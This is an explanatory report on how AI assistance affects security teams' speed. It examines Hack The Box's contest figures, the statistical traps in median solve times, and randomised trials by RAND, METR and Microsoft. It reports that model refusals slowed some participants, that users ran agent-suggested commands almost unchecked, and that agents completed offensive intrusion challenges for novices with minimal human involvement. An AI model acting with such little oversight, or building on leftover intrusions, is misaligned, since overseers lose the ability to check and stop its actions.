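# When AI assistance slows security teams: unproductive loops, verification and oversight

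## Security teams, AI agents and the measures of speed

Security teams protect an organisation's computers, networks and data, and many now delegate some of this work to programs built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In March 2026 Hack The Box, a company that sells security training and runs hacking competitions, announced results from a contest in which 120 teams with AI and 958 teams without it attempted the same 36 challenges. The announcement was mostly about gains, and the best teams with AI completed challenges 312% faster than their counterparts without it. However, lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower, and the company said that they often got stuck in "unproductive loops". It did not say which teams they were compared with or how it calculated the figure. Although AI apparently slowed these teams, the company said that it also helped lower-ranked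 teams to solve more challenges.

Hack The Box calls the two groups "AI-augmented" and "human-only". Plainer terms are "AI-assisted team", for one that works with a chat assistant or an agent, and "unaided team", for one that works without AI.

### The work, and the contests that stand in for it

Security teams spend much of their day on alerts. Detection software raises an alert when network activity matches a rule. Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC), the monitoring unit, then decide which alerts point to a real intrusion, a process called alert triage. Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe the wider task as filtering, prioritising, correlating and contextualising alerts. This means that analysts discard the noise, put the remaining alerts in order, link those that belong to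 the same event and add enough background for somebody to make a decision.

Most alerts are benign, but an analyst has to look into each one to know that. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on fourteen months in a large university's SOC, where two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts. A typical alert might name an outside internet address. The analyst looks up its reputation, searches the logs for the internal address that contacted it, finds out which device was using that internal address at the time, and finds the device's owner. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab into the next and waiting. Deciding whether an alert was an intrusion took a small fraction of the time.

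An alert that passes triage leads to an investigation into what happened, which machines were affected, and whether the activity is still going on. Security teams also look for vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in software or configuration that an intruder could use. When they find a possible vulnerability, someone must confirm that it exists in the running system, because a false report wastes the time of whoever is asked to fix the problem.

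Researchers can rarely time this work accurately. In the university SOC, no system recorded when an analyst began working by hand on a ticket, the SOC's file on an alert, and Banstola and colleagues considered a controlled experiment infeasible. Much of the evidence on AI and speed therefore comes from capture-the-flag competitions (CTFs), timed contests in which teams solve security puzzles and prove each solution by submitting a hidden string called the flag.

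*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual competition format. Every team receives the same challenges, each with a description and material to analyse, such as a disk image or a recording of network traffic, and sometimes a live service in a sealed-off environment. Harder challenges earn more points, and organisers commonly use time to break ties. The researchers' own event ran for 24 hours on a university campus, with 17 challenges worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points. NeuroGrid, the competition behind the March 2026 announcement, ran for 72 hours in November 2025.

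Capture-the-flag competitions are useful for measuring performance because every team has the same time limit and no judge is needed to decide whether a team has found the flag. Organisers can also write new challenges, as they did for Tang and colleagues' event, which makes it unlikely that a participant or a model has already seen a published solution.

However, a CTF leaves out much of what security teams deal with. Every challenge has a planted solution, whereas an analyst who opens an alert does not know whether there is anything to find. The NeuroGrid challenges were also offensive security problems, so they are closer to searching for vulnerabilities than to triage. And most real findings have no flag to submit that would show whether they are correct. Banstola and colleagues compared an AI assistant's verdicts with those of analysts on 108 tickets. On seven of them, the assistant's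 draft classified the activity as malicious but the analyst closed the ticket as benign. One of the seven was a clear error by the assistant. The researchers considered the other six to be judgement calls, five of which depended on how much weight to give an internet address's clean reputation against a match with a known malicious pattern.

### From chat assistant to agent

With a chat assistant, a person describes the problem, the assistant suggests a command, and the person runs it and pastes the result back. An AI agent is a language model that plans a step, runs a tool or command itself, reads the result and repeats.

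The pattern goes back to Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, and the assistant in the university SOC still followed it in 2026. The model alternates between written reasoning, which the researchers call thoughts, and actions, and each action returns an observation. A thought changes nothing in the outside world. It only adds to the context, the text that the model has before it when it answers: instructions, earlier messages and tool output. In the notation of Yao and colleagues, the context at step *t* is

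*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

where each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action. Earlier steps, mistakes included, are thus part of the material from which the model produces the next one.

A harmless piece of log analysis shows the cycle at work. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, started from an invented alert about a web server that read "Suspicious behaviour" and gave no further detail. They combined it with thirty minutes of logs and let a language model investigate:

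1. A fixed query counts the events in the logs and lists the most frequent alert types and network addresses. The model receives this overview together with the alert.
2. The model plans. It chooses up to four ready-made queries, may write one of its own, and picks words such as "failure" to look for in the plain-text logs.
3. Software runs the queries and the word search, and returns what they find.
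4. A second call to the model summarises the results and points out any clear evidence for or against a real attack.
5. A third call reads only that summary and gives one of four answers: malicious, benign, uncertain, or further investigation required. The last of these sends the process back to the planning step.

The researchers describe this pipeline as more defined than that of a fully autonomous agent. They allowed at most two rounds and noted that a longer process would need a proper condition to ensure it ended. Their cap is a simple stop rule, a limit set before work begins at which an attempt is ended or changed.

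Whether a system is an agent does not determine what it has permission to do. The assistant that Banstola and colleagues built ran its own queries but had read-only access, so it could not close a ticket or disable an account. A run that went wrong wasted an investigation but left the SOC's systems unchanged.

The campus competition offered both arrangements on the same challenges. Participants had a chat assistant, typically ran the commands it suggested on their own machines, and submitted their own flags. Four autonomous agents, using models from the same family, worked through the challenges separately, and each attempt ended when the agent produced a valid flag or exhausted its budget. The chat arrangement lets a person judge each command before running it, but Tang and colleagues measured a median of 23 seconds between a suggested command and the participant's message with the output,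 and participants rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions after review. The person who wrote the challenges read a sample of the logs and thought that users were in effect serving as an interface between the assistant and the machine. Oversight means that a person watches the assistant's work and has the power to redirect, stop or refuse it, and someone who runs whatever the assistant suggests has that power but isn't using it.

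NeuroGrid's AI-assisted teams fell somewhere between the two. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a briefing for security executives, reports that these teams used agents under human oversight but gives no figures on how often people stepped in.

An unproductive loop is a series of repeated attempts that neither advance the task nor yield information that changes the next attempt. If an agent searches the logs for one word, finds nothing and tries a different word, the repetition is useful because the empty result has ruled something out. If it runs the first search again over the same logs, it learns nothing. In 2022, when the pattern was new, Yao and colleagues already listed the repetition of earlier thoughts and actions as a frequent error.

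### Solving more, solving faster and solving correctly

People who say that AI makes a team "better" or "more productive" may mean any of three outcomes. The solve rate is the share of teams, or of attempts, that complete a challenge. The time to solve is how long a team takes to complete a challenge, and it is defined only for teams that finish. Correctness is whether the answer is right.

Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports the first two separately. Among teams that attempted at least one challenge, 73.3% of AI-assisted teams completed one or more, against 46% of unaided teams. The company measured speed as the median solve time among the teams that solved each challenge. This leaves out the teams that failed, which can produce odd results.

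Suppose ten unaided teams attempt a challenge and two solve it, in 40 and 60 minutes, for a median of 50. Ten equally able teams attempt it with AI. The two strongest finish in 30 and 50 minutes, and three others, who would have failed on their own, finish in 90, 100 and 110. The solve rate has risen from 20% to 50%, and the median time to solve has also risen, from 50 minutes to 90, although no team has become slower. An assistant can also make the group look faster by leading the slower teams to give up, which lowers the median. A comparison of medians is therefore a poor guide to uplift, the difference that access to AI makes to what a person or team achieves, unless solve rates accompany it.

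The advantages in speed and solve rate also diverged among the top NeuroGrid teams. In the top 5%, teams with AI were about 4.1 times as fast as those without, but their solve rate was only 1.69 times as high, compared with 3.2 times across all teams. The best unaided team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

Time to solve also depends on when the clock starts. In Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, a review of the company's yearly contests for business teams, the median solve came 1,564 minutes after the start of the competition in 2024 and 827 minutes after it in 2026. Those minutes include sleep, meals and any other challenges the team attempted first. The mix of challenges and competitors also changed over the period. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reasonably treats the drop as evidence of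 when useful work happened rather than of how skilled anyone became.

The university SOC used a different measure again, the time from when an analyst loaded a ticket into the assistant until the analyst closed it. This included time spent on other alerts and time between shifts. The results ranged from 2.2 minutes to roughly five days, with a median of 11.5 minutes. To compare this with manual work, Banstola and colleagues had only the analysts' own estimates. One analyst had estimated about 15 minutes for a usual ticket by hand and closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes with the assistant. That suggests a saving, but it compares a measured time with an estimate from memory, and the analysts chose which tickets to bring to the assistant.

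Correctness is the easiest of the three to overlook, because in a CTF a wrong flag earns nothing, so every challenge counted as solved was solved correctly. But an analyst can close a ticket in five minutes with the wrong verdict, and it will be counted as a quick success in the timing data. Banstola and colleagues measured how much of the assistant's draft reached the final report, and they caution that analysts who had read the assistant's reasoning were not independent judges of its accuracy. Eilertsen and colleagues addressed this problem by choosing logs for which they knew the answer, with one set from the period of a recorded attack and the other from outside that period.

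A team at work has no such answer key and must rely on verification, which means testing an output against evidence other than the assistant's own claims. A fair measure of speed has to include the time this takes. If checking the output takes longer than doing the ticket by hand, the assistant has slowed the analyst down, however quickly it produced its draft.

### Two kinds of skill

Hack The Box attributed the time weaker teams lost to a lack of "strong oversight and fluency". Fluency here means AI fluency, which is skill in choosing what to hand over to the assistant, briefing it, judging its progress and redirecting it. This differs from domain expertise, which is knowledge of the security work itself, such as what a normal log looks like, which explanation is plausible and what would count as proof.

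A person can know security well without being fluent with AI, and the reverse. Tang and colleagues scored their 41 participants on both, using self-reports of their knowledge of the CTF subject areas and of how many security challenges they had already solved with AI. Nineteen people counted as intermediate or expert on each scale, but the two groups were not identical. The measures are rough, since a count of solved challenges is at best a sign of fluency and people are not always good judges of their own knowledge. But they separate knowledge from fluency, which a competition ranking combines.

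An "expert team" here means any team doing expert work, whatever its members' skill, including a group of first-year analysts triaging alerts. Hack The Box uses "elite" more narrowly, for the top 5% of the ranking. Its briefing links career stages to the rankings and discusses early-career staff under the figures for all teams, but a team's rank does not measure its experience. A team may finish low because it knows little about security, uses its assistant badly, or has members with other commitments.

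## Judging the claim that weaker AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower

The 12.5% figure comes from a single contest, NeuroGrid, which ran from 20 to 23 November 2025. Its challenges covered nine subject areas and four levels of difficulty. In total, 156 AI-assisted and 1,337 unaided teams registered, and 1,078 of them attempted at least one challenge. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, an executive briefing also titled *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, gives the results for those 1,078 teams.

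### The published results

AI-assisted teams had the higher solve rate at every level of the ranking that Hack The Box published. Towards the top, their solve-rate advantage shrank and their speed advantage grew.

| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, as a multiple of the unaided rate | Speed advantage with AI | Time with AI for a task that takes an unaided team 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 43% | 42 minutes |
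| Top 25% | 2.84 | no single figure | – |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 186% | 21 minutes |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 312% | 15 minutes |

The last column converts the claimed speed differences into time. A team that is *s*% faster than another needs 1/(1 + *s*/100) of the other's time, so a team that is "312% faster" needs 1/4.12, or about 24%, of the time. By the same convention, a team that is 12.5% slower works at 0.875 of the other's speed and needs about 69 minutes to do what the other does in an hour. If Hack The Box instead meant that solve times were 12.5% longer, the slower team needs 67.5 minutes. Either way, the claimed loss is about eight minutes per hour, which is small compared with the gains claimed for the top teams.

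Those gains are based on very few teams. If Hack The Box took the top 5% within each group, the AI-assisted figures cover six teams, and fewer on any challenge that some of the six failed.

The AI-assisted teams' advantage in solve rate also varied with difficulty. The ratio was 2.40 on challenges rated Very Easy, peaked at 3.89 on Medium and fell to 2.97 on Hard. The best unaided team completed three challenges that no AI-assisted team solved. By subject, the ratio ranged from 5.15 in secure coding to 1.68 in forensics, which means reconstructing events from evidence such as logs and disk images. Forensics is probably the closest of the nine subjects to a SOC's investigations, so a SOC manager has little reason to expect the headline ratio of 3.2 in that work.

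Hack The Box calculated these ratios by dividing the AI-assisted solve rate by the unaided rate for each challenge, then taking the mean of the results. This prevents the most popular challenges from dominating, but it gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly anyone solved. Suppose that 30% of AI-assisted teams and 20% of unaided teams solve one challenge, and that 5% and 1% solve another. The ratios are 1.5 and 5, and their mean is 3.25. Pooling the two challenges gives a ratio of only 1.67.

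Teams that solved nothing also account for much of the overall gap. Among teams that completed at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of about 1.7. More than half of the unaided teams, 517 of 958, attempted at least one challenge but completed none. Some may have tried hard, and others may have just opened one challenge out of curiosity.

The briefing contains some errors. Hack The Box says that 87 of the 120 AI-assisted teams completed a challenge and gives this as 73.3%, but 87 of 120 is 72.5%. It also describes coding (2.09) and reversing (2.17), which is working out what a program does without its source code, as near parity among elite teams, although both ratios are higher than the 1.69 it gives for elite teams overall. These errors don't change the broad picture, but they suggest that nobody checked the numbers very carefully, which matters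 for a figure as small as 12.5%.

### Three incompatible accounts of speed

Hack The Box repeated the 12.5% figure in a blog post, again without giving a comparison group or method, and other outlets then added details. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the weaker teams were slower "than comparable human-only teams". According to Digitalisation World's *AI vs. human*, they were slower "on average". Both additions are plausible readings of the company's sentence, but neither appears in it, and someone who reads only one of these articles will take the addition for a finding.

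The speed figures changed in a similar way. The briefing's 1.4 and 4.1 are ratios of solve times, but in its March 2026 press release Hack The Box described them as "up to 4.1x more output" for elite teams and 1.4 times more for all teams. IT Brief New Zealand then wrote that AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times more tasks. The elite teams' solve rate was only 1.69 times as high.

The briefing contains neither the 12.5% figure nor any other speed figure for weaker teams. Its published groups are nested, so the top 5% is included in the top 10%, the top 10% in the top 25%, and the top 25% in "all teams". Hack The Box applies the figures for all teams to early-career staff, even though those figures include the best teams. The company also calls the speed ratio of 1.4 a "floor" and claims gains "across all levels of seniority". But that ratio is an average across all teams, not a minimum,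 and no such floor can exist if one group of teams was slower with AI.

The press release and the 43% in the briefing could both be right, because AI-assisted teams could be faster overall while the weakest of them were slower. The 43% is harder to reconcile with Help Net Security's March 2026 article *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, which describes AI-assisted teams as "marginally slower on average" across all solving teams. Hack The Box reports that they were 43% faster across the same population.

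A full report might settle this, but no separate report appears to be public, although Hack The Box invites readers on its blog to download one alongside the briefing. The "full report" offered on a registration page that Hack The Box paid for on the Australian site iTnews has the same title as the briefing, and so does the source that the company cites at the end of the briefing.

One possible explanation is that Help Net Security was describing mean times and Hack The Box was describing medians. This is a guess, but an example shows how it could happen. Suppose five unaided teams solve a challenge in 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 minutes, so that their mean and median are both 60. Five AI-assisted teams solve it in 25, 35, 42, 60 and 148 minutes. Their median is 42, which makes them 43% faster, but the slowest team raises their mean to 62, which makes them slightly slower. Help Net Security may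 equally have misread a chart or used an earlier version of the figures.

Hack The Box does not explain how it combined 36 pairs of medians, one pair for each challenge, into one percentage.

### How a comparison of solvers can mislead

The mean and median in that example both leave out the teams that failed. This distorts a comparison most where AI most changes the number of successful teams, which in NeuroGrid was lower down the ranking. On the Easy challenges, 20.1% of AI-assisted teams succeeded, compared with 5.9% of unaided teams. A median among solvers therefore compares the middle of the most successful fifth of one group with the middle of the most successful 6% of the other.

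An invented example shows how this could produce a slowdown like the one in the press release. Ten teams attempt one challenge without AI and an equally hard one with it. Times are in minutes.

| Team | Unaided | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 |
| B | 80 | 70 |
| C | 100 | 85 |
| D | 120 | 100 |
| E | not solved | 120 |
| F | not solved | 150 |
| G | not solved | 180 |
| H | not solved | 200 |
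| I and J | not solved | not solved |
| **Median among solvers** | **90** | **110** |
| **Mean of all ten, failures counted as 240** | **180** | **143.5** |

The median time among teams that solved the challenge rose by 22%, even though teams A to D each finished sooner with AI and teams E to H finished a challenge they had previously failed.

The last row corrects for this by including all ten teams. It counts a team that never finishes as if it had taken the full time allowed, here 240 minutes. For *n* teams with times *t*₁ to *t*ₙ and a cap of *τ* (tau), the measure is

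capped mean = (1/*n*) × [min(*t*₁, *τ*) + … + min(*t*ₙ, *τ*)]

where a failure counts as *τ*. The four unaided solvers took 360 minutes between them and the six failures add 1,440, which gives 1,800 minutes, or 180 per team. With AI, the eight solvers took 955 minutes and the two failures add 480, which gives 143.5 per team. Statisticians call this a restricted mean.

The cap has to be set in advance because it affects the size of the result. The same data give 324 minutes against 191.5 with a cap of 480 minutes, and 94 against 90.5 with a cap of 100 minutes. The sensible choice is the time the team would have had. For NeuroGrid that would be 72 hours, but each failure would then count as 4,320 minutes and the result would mostly reflect the solve rate. For a contest that long, it is more informative to show what share of all teams had solved the challenge after one, two, four hours and so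 on.

Another check is to compare equal shares of both groups. In the invented case, the fastest four of the ten unaided teams have a median of 90 minutes and the fastest four with AI have a median of 77.5 minutes, so the comparison correctly shows the AI-assisted teams as faster. Hack The Box could run this check on NeuroGrid using the solve times and the number of teams that attempted each challenge.

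This kind of selection could explain the entire 12.5% slowdown, or some weaker teams may really have lost time. The same bias would make AI look worse in the comparison of all solving teams, so if the two groups were otherwise alike, the 43% figure would, if anything, understate the benefit.

### Whether AI caused the slowdown

Hack The Box's explanation is that weaker teams got stuck in loops because they lacked oversight and fluency. This assumes that the AI-assisted and unaided teams were otherwise similar, that a low rank meant low skill, that people were directing the AI, and that loops took up the extra time. There are reasons to doubt each assumption.

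Teams chose whether to enter the AI-only competition or the separate human-only version. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025), written by an entrant who came fifth with an AI agent, describes the AI-only competition, which offered $50,000 in AI credits to the top three teams. A prize like that attracts people who build agents. The winner, Alias Robotics, develops one, and its staff describe the victory in *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025). A team in the human-only version could be one person. In a separate account, also titled *Neurogrid CTF*, diemoeve reports entering alone and finishing in the top four. A difference between the two fields may therefore reflect who entered each event, how large their teams were and how many hours they worked, as well as the effect of AI.

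Many AI entries also worked very differently from an analyst using an assistant. 0ca ran an autonomous agent on several machines in parallel and describes the human role as "purely supervisory", which meant launching the agents, noticing when they stopped and encouraging them to try something else. 0ca worked interactively with the AI in only one of the five phases, and that phase produced five solved challenges. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues likewise describe a highly automated system in which people can intervene. When Tang and colleagues later asked one of the top NeuroGrid teams to run its agent on their own challenges, the team reported that it simply told the agent to "solve the challenge". Hack The Box states in the briefing that AI teams had a human in the loop, but in the press release only that they "often" did. If the slow entries at the bottom of the table were agents that nobody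 was watching, their times are weak evidence of how a junior analyst would perform with an assistant.

Rank is a problem because it is an outcome of the contest. Hack The Box sorted the teams by how well they did and then compared their speed, so a team could land in the lower group because it was slow. This can create the reported pattern even when skill plays no part. Suppose six teams are equally skilled and luck decides their times. Three unaided teams finish in 40, 60 and 80 minutes. Three AI-assisted teams finish in 20, 60 and 100, a wider spread because they happened to pick better or worse models. When the teams are matched by rank, the best AI-assisted team is twice as fast as the best unaided one, and the worst takes 25% longer than its counterpart. AI seems to speed up experts and slow down novices, even though all the teams were equally skilled. To test the claim properly, the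 company would need a measure of skill from before the contest, such as each team's results in earlier events without AI.

A solve can also be late for ordinary reasons. 0ca had a limited budget, so it began with a free model and brought in OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex only on the last day, when it solved four challenges, two of them rated Hard. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that another AI team started 15 hours after the others. Hack The Box does not say when its clock for NeuroGrid started. If it started with the contest, as in the company's yearly contests for business teams, each of that team's solve times includes the 900 minutes before the team began.

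The participants disagree about why teams slowed down. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues note that 0ca's score rose by 834 points an hour in the first 12 hours but only 163 an hour in the final 24, and they blame the design of rival agents. 0ca mentions limits of money, time and health, and too much caution about using the strongest models. The winning agent also slowed down, from about 3,500 points an hour in the first six hours, when it reached 20,842 points, to about 350 an hour between then and hour 43, when it had 33,917. Teams tend to solve the easier challenges first, so almost any team's progress will slow as the hard ones remain. No one can tell from the scores alone whether a team slowed for this reason or because its agent was stuck.

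Records of what the agents did would help, but Hack The Box has published no count of loops, no measure of how often people intervened and no test of fluency. On its blog it advises companies to track "loop rates", but it gives none for NeuroGrid. The organisers probably have an unpublished record of repeated wrong submissions, because AI teams had to start challenge environments and submit flags through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for models to call outside tools. 0ca has published full logs of the agents' attempts, which anyone can search for loops, but they come from a fifth-placed entry, not one of the weaker teams.

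Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the explanation because it sells security training. It presents the slowdown as part of a "productivity illusion" among less experienced staff that training in security and AI would cure. The explanation could still be right, since researchers have observed agents repeating themselves in other settings, and people who cannot judge an agent's progress plausibly let it run for too long. But the 12.5% figure is too poorly specified to use in a staffing plan or business case. At most, it gives team leaders a reason to check whether the same thing is happening in their own teams.

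In an August 2026 brief on its contests for business teams, Hack The Box restated NeuroGrid's solve-rate and speed advantages but left out the 12.5% figure. It added figures from that year's contest, Project Nightfall, which ran from 15 to 20 May. Entrants registered 93 accounts for AI agents across 54 teams, and 46 of those accounts were active. Agents were on 17 of the top 25 teams and 33 of the top 100. They made up 2.7% of registered accounts but submitted 4.2% of the flags and earned 4.6% of the points.

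This could suggest that agents help strong teams most. Hack The Box cautions that the association "does not prove that agents caused stronger performance". Help Net Security repeats the caution, but also remarks that the people who might have needed help mostly did not bring an agent and did not close the gap. Whether a team brought an agent is a poor guide to whether it used AI. Hack The Box allowed every team to use AI as a "co-pilot" for tasks such as summarising logs, drafting scripts and suggesting hypotheses, and ruled out only autonomous or semi-autonomous solving. A team with no agent account may therefore have used a chat assistant for five days.

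The agents' share of the flags is no better as evidence. Most teams with an agent finished in the top 100, so the people on those teams probably also submitted more flags than the average entrant. Comparing agents with people on the same teams would be more useful, but the brief does not include that comparison. Even then, we would not know how the teams would have done without their agents. To find out, an organiser would have to assign agents to teams at random.

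## Judging randomised trials, and running one on your own team

Teams at NeuroGrid chose whether to compete with AI, so differences between the teams that used it and those that didn't may have little to do with AI. A randomised controlled trial removes this problem by giving AI to randomly chosen participants, or for randomly chosen tasks, and using the rest as a control group. If Hack The Box had assigned teams this way, both groups would have had similar proportions of people who build agents, one-person teams, and teams that lost interest on the second day.

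Chance can still give one group better people or easier tasks. Researchers express this uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range of effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. Suppose a trial finds that tasks take 10% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% shorter to 25% longer. AI may have shortened the tasks slightly or lengthened them considerably. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if the interval excludes zero. An insignificant result is inconclusive and does not show that AI has no effect.

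Random assignment only makes the full groups comparable, so a comparison of finishers alone can still mislead, as it could at NeuroGrid.

Researchers often call these experiments "uplift studies". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. The effect can also be zero or negative.

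### RAND's trial with chatbots and its re-test with agents

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned the research organisation RAND to find out how much AI helps less skilled people carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted security challenges, including three "attack chains" that each required a complete intrusion into a test system. Half of the participants had AI chatbots, using models that included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

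AI made no statistically significant difference to most completion rates in any skill tier. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI, so those chains could hardly have shown a difference. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background.

Those numbers are uncertain because the groups were small. If the two tiers were the same size, each of the four groups had about 39 people. By a rough calculation, the difference in completion rate between two such groups has a margin of error of up to 22 percentage points either way, so a difference of 18 points could easily be due to chance. The gap between the novices' gain and the technical participants' gain is even less certain, with a margin of up to 31 points.

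In the trial, novices who completed a challenge did so "2.2 times faster" with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither result was statistically significant, and both cover only the people who finished. However, the less skilled participants appeared to gain more speed, contrary to Hack The Box's claim.

Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. They think it gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every step. Refusals also slowed participants down. Half of those with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups. Some of the delay therefore came from the models' safeguards rather than from how well people used the models.

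RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, and the model use cost less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung. The human participants had been given eight hours, and almost all had failed the harder challenges.

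The first trial is therefore out of date as a guide to what a novice can achieve with AI. It still shows how people fared with the chatbots of 2025, and its random assignment remains sound. The re-test had no control group and did not measure people. It shows that an agent could do these tasks almost alone, but not how much faster a security team would work with one. RAND also replaced both the older models with newer ones and the chatbots with agents, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

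Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that another model had made on the same target. They treat this as a security risk, because an agent could build on an earlier intrusion that nobody had fully cleaned up. It also distorts measurement, because an agent that starts from another agent's partial work will look faster than it is. Anyone comparing agents should reset the test system between attempts.

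Nobody defended the targets in these challenges. Sperisen and colleagues note that such tests leave out any help AI gives defenders, and recommend adding active defenders to future evaluations. A SOC manager can conclude from the re-test that a trial of last year's chatbot may be a poor guide to this year's agent, but not that an agent will triage alerts well.

### Developers who felt faster but were slower

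The best-known trial in which AI slowed skilled people down comes from software development. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran it at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects that the developers had contributed to for an average of five years.

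Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because the tasks were already defined, developers couldn't make one larger or smaller to suit the condition. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without it, and the average task took about two hours. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available between February and June 2025.

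Becker and colleagues define the effect as

*S* = (mean time with AI allowed ÷ mean time with AI disallowed) − 1

so a positive value means a slowdown. In the raw data, *S* was 34%. But the tasks that the coin flip had sent to the AI condition were slightly harder, judging by the forecasts. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated a slowdown of 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The evidence for some slowdown was fairly good, but its size was very uncertain.

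The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. A 20% cut would shorten a one-hour task to 48 minutes, but the measured effect would lengthen it to about 71. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts 38%.

The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times in both conditions, where 1 would be a perfect match. But they misjudged how AI affected those times. A team leader who asks experienced analysts whether an assistant saves time may likewise get a sincere but wrong answer.

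To see where the time went, Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds and analysed 84 of those hours, covering 74 tasks. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time, and waiting for it took 4%. They were also idle somewhat more often.

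The researchers considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI and used it where it did not help.
- They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add.
- The projects were large and complex, with more than a million lines of code on average.
- The output was unreliable, and the developers accepted less than 44% of it.
- The AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that the developers had built up about their projects.

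Several of these could apply to an analyst who has spent years on the same network and knows which server always looks odd. Even useful output needed work. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* that Rush told Fortune most participants had to spend a lot of time cleaning up code to fit the project.

Inexperience with AI is a less convincing explanation. Of the participants, 93% had used language models before and 44% had used Cursor, although Rogelberg writes that the tools were brand new to them. AI slowed developers with Cursor experience by a similar amount, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. But Becker and colleagues warn that comparisons between subgroups are weak evidence with only 16 developers.

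The tools have changed a great deal since then, and in August 2025 METR began a second trial to measure the effect again. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, leaned towards a speedup. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time among the original developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include zero.

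METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each without AI but two hours each with it. All ten take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 64%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show no saving.

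METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some developers did not finish tasks on which they could not use AI. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, and found it hard to say how long either had taken. METR believes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The 19% slowdown is therefore best treated as a historical result, but the gap between how fast developers felt they were working and their measured speed is still a good reason to time the work.

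### Trials with security analysts

Microsoft ran some of the largest controlled trials of security work, using its own products. Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security Whitepaper*, tested an assistant built into the company's security software. They recruited 149 novices in October 2023 and 147 professionals that winter, and randomly gave half of each group access to the assistant. Participants investigated two simulated incidents. They summarised what had happened, analysed scripts the intruder had used, answered factual questions and chose how to respond.

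The table gives the change in time that Edelman and colleagues attribute to the assistant at equal accuracy. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if *p* is below 0.05.

| Task | Professionals | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Incident summary | 46.2% faster (*p* < 0.01) | 28.5% faster (*p* = 0.07) |
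| Script analysis | 10.1% faster (*p* = 0.15) | 22.0% faster (*p* = 0.01) |
| Incident report | 20.5% faster (*p* = 0.01) | 16.7% faster (*p* = 0.04) |
| Response | 26.3% slower (*p* < 0.01) | 19.2% faster (*p* = 0.11) |
| All tasks | 23.1% faster (*p* < 0.01) | 25.9% faster (*p* < 0.01) |

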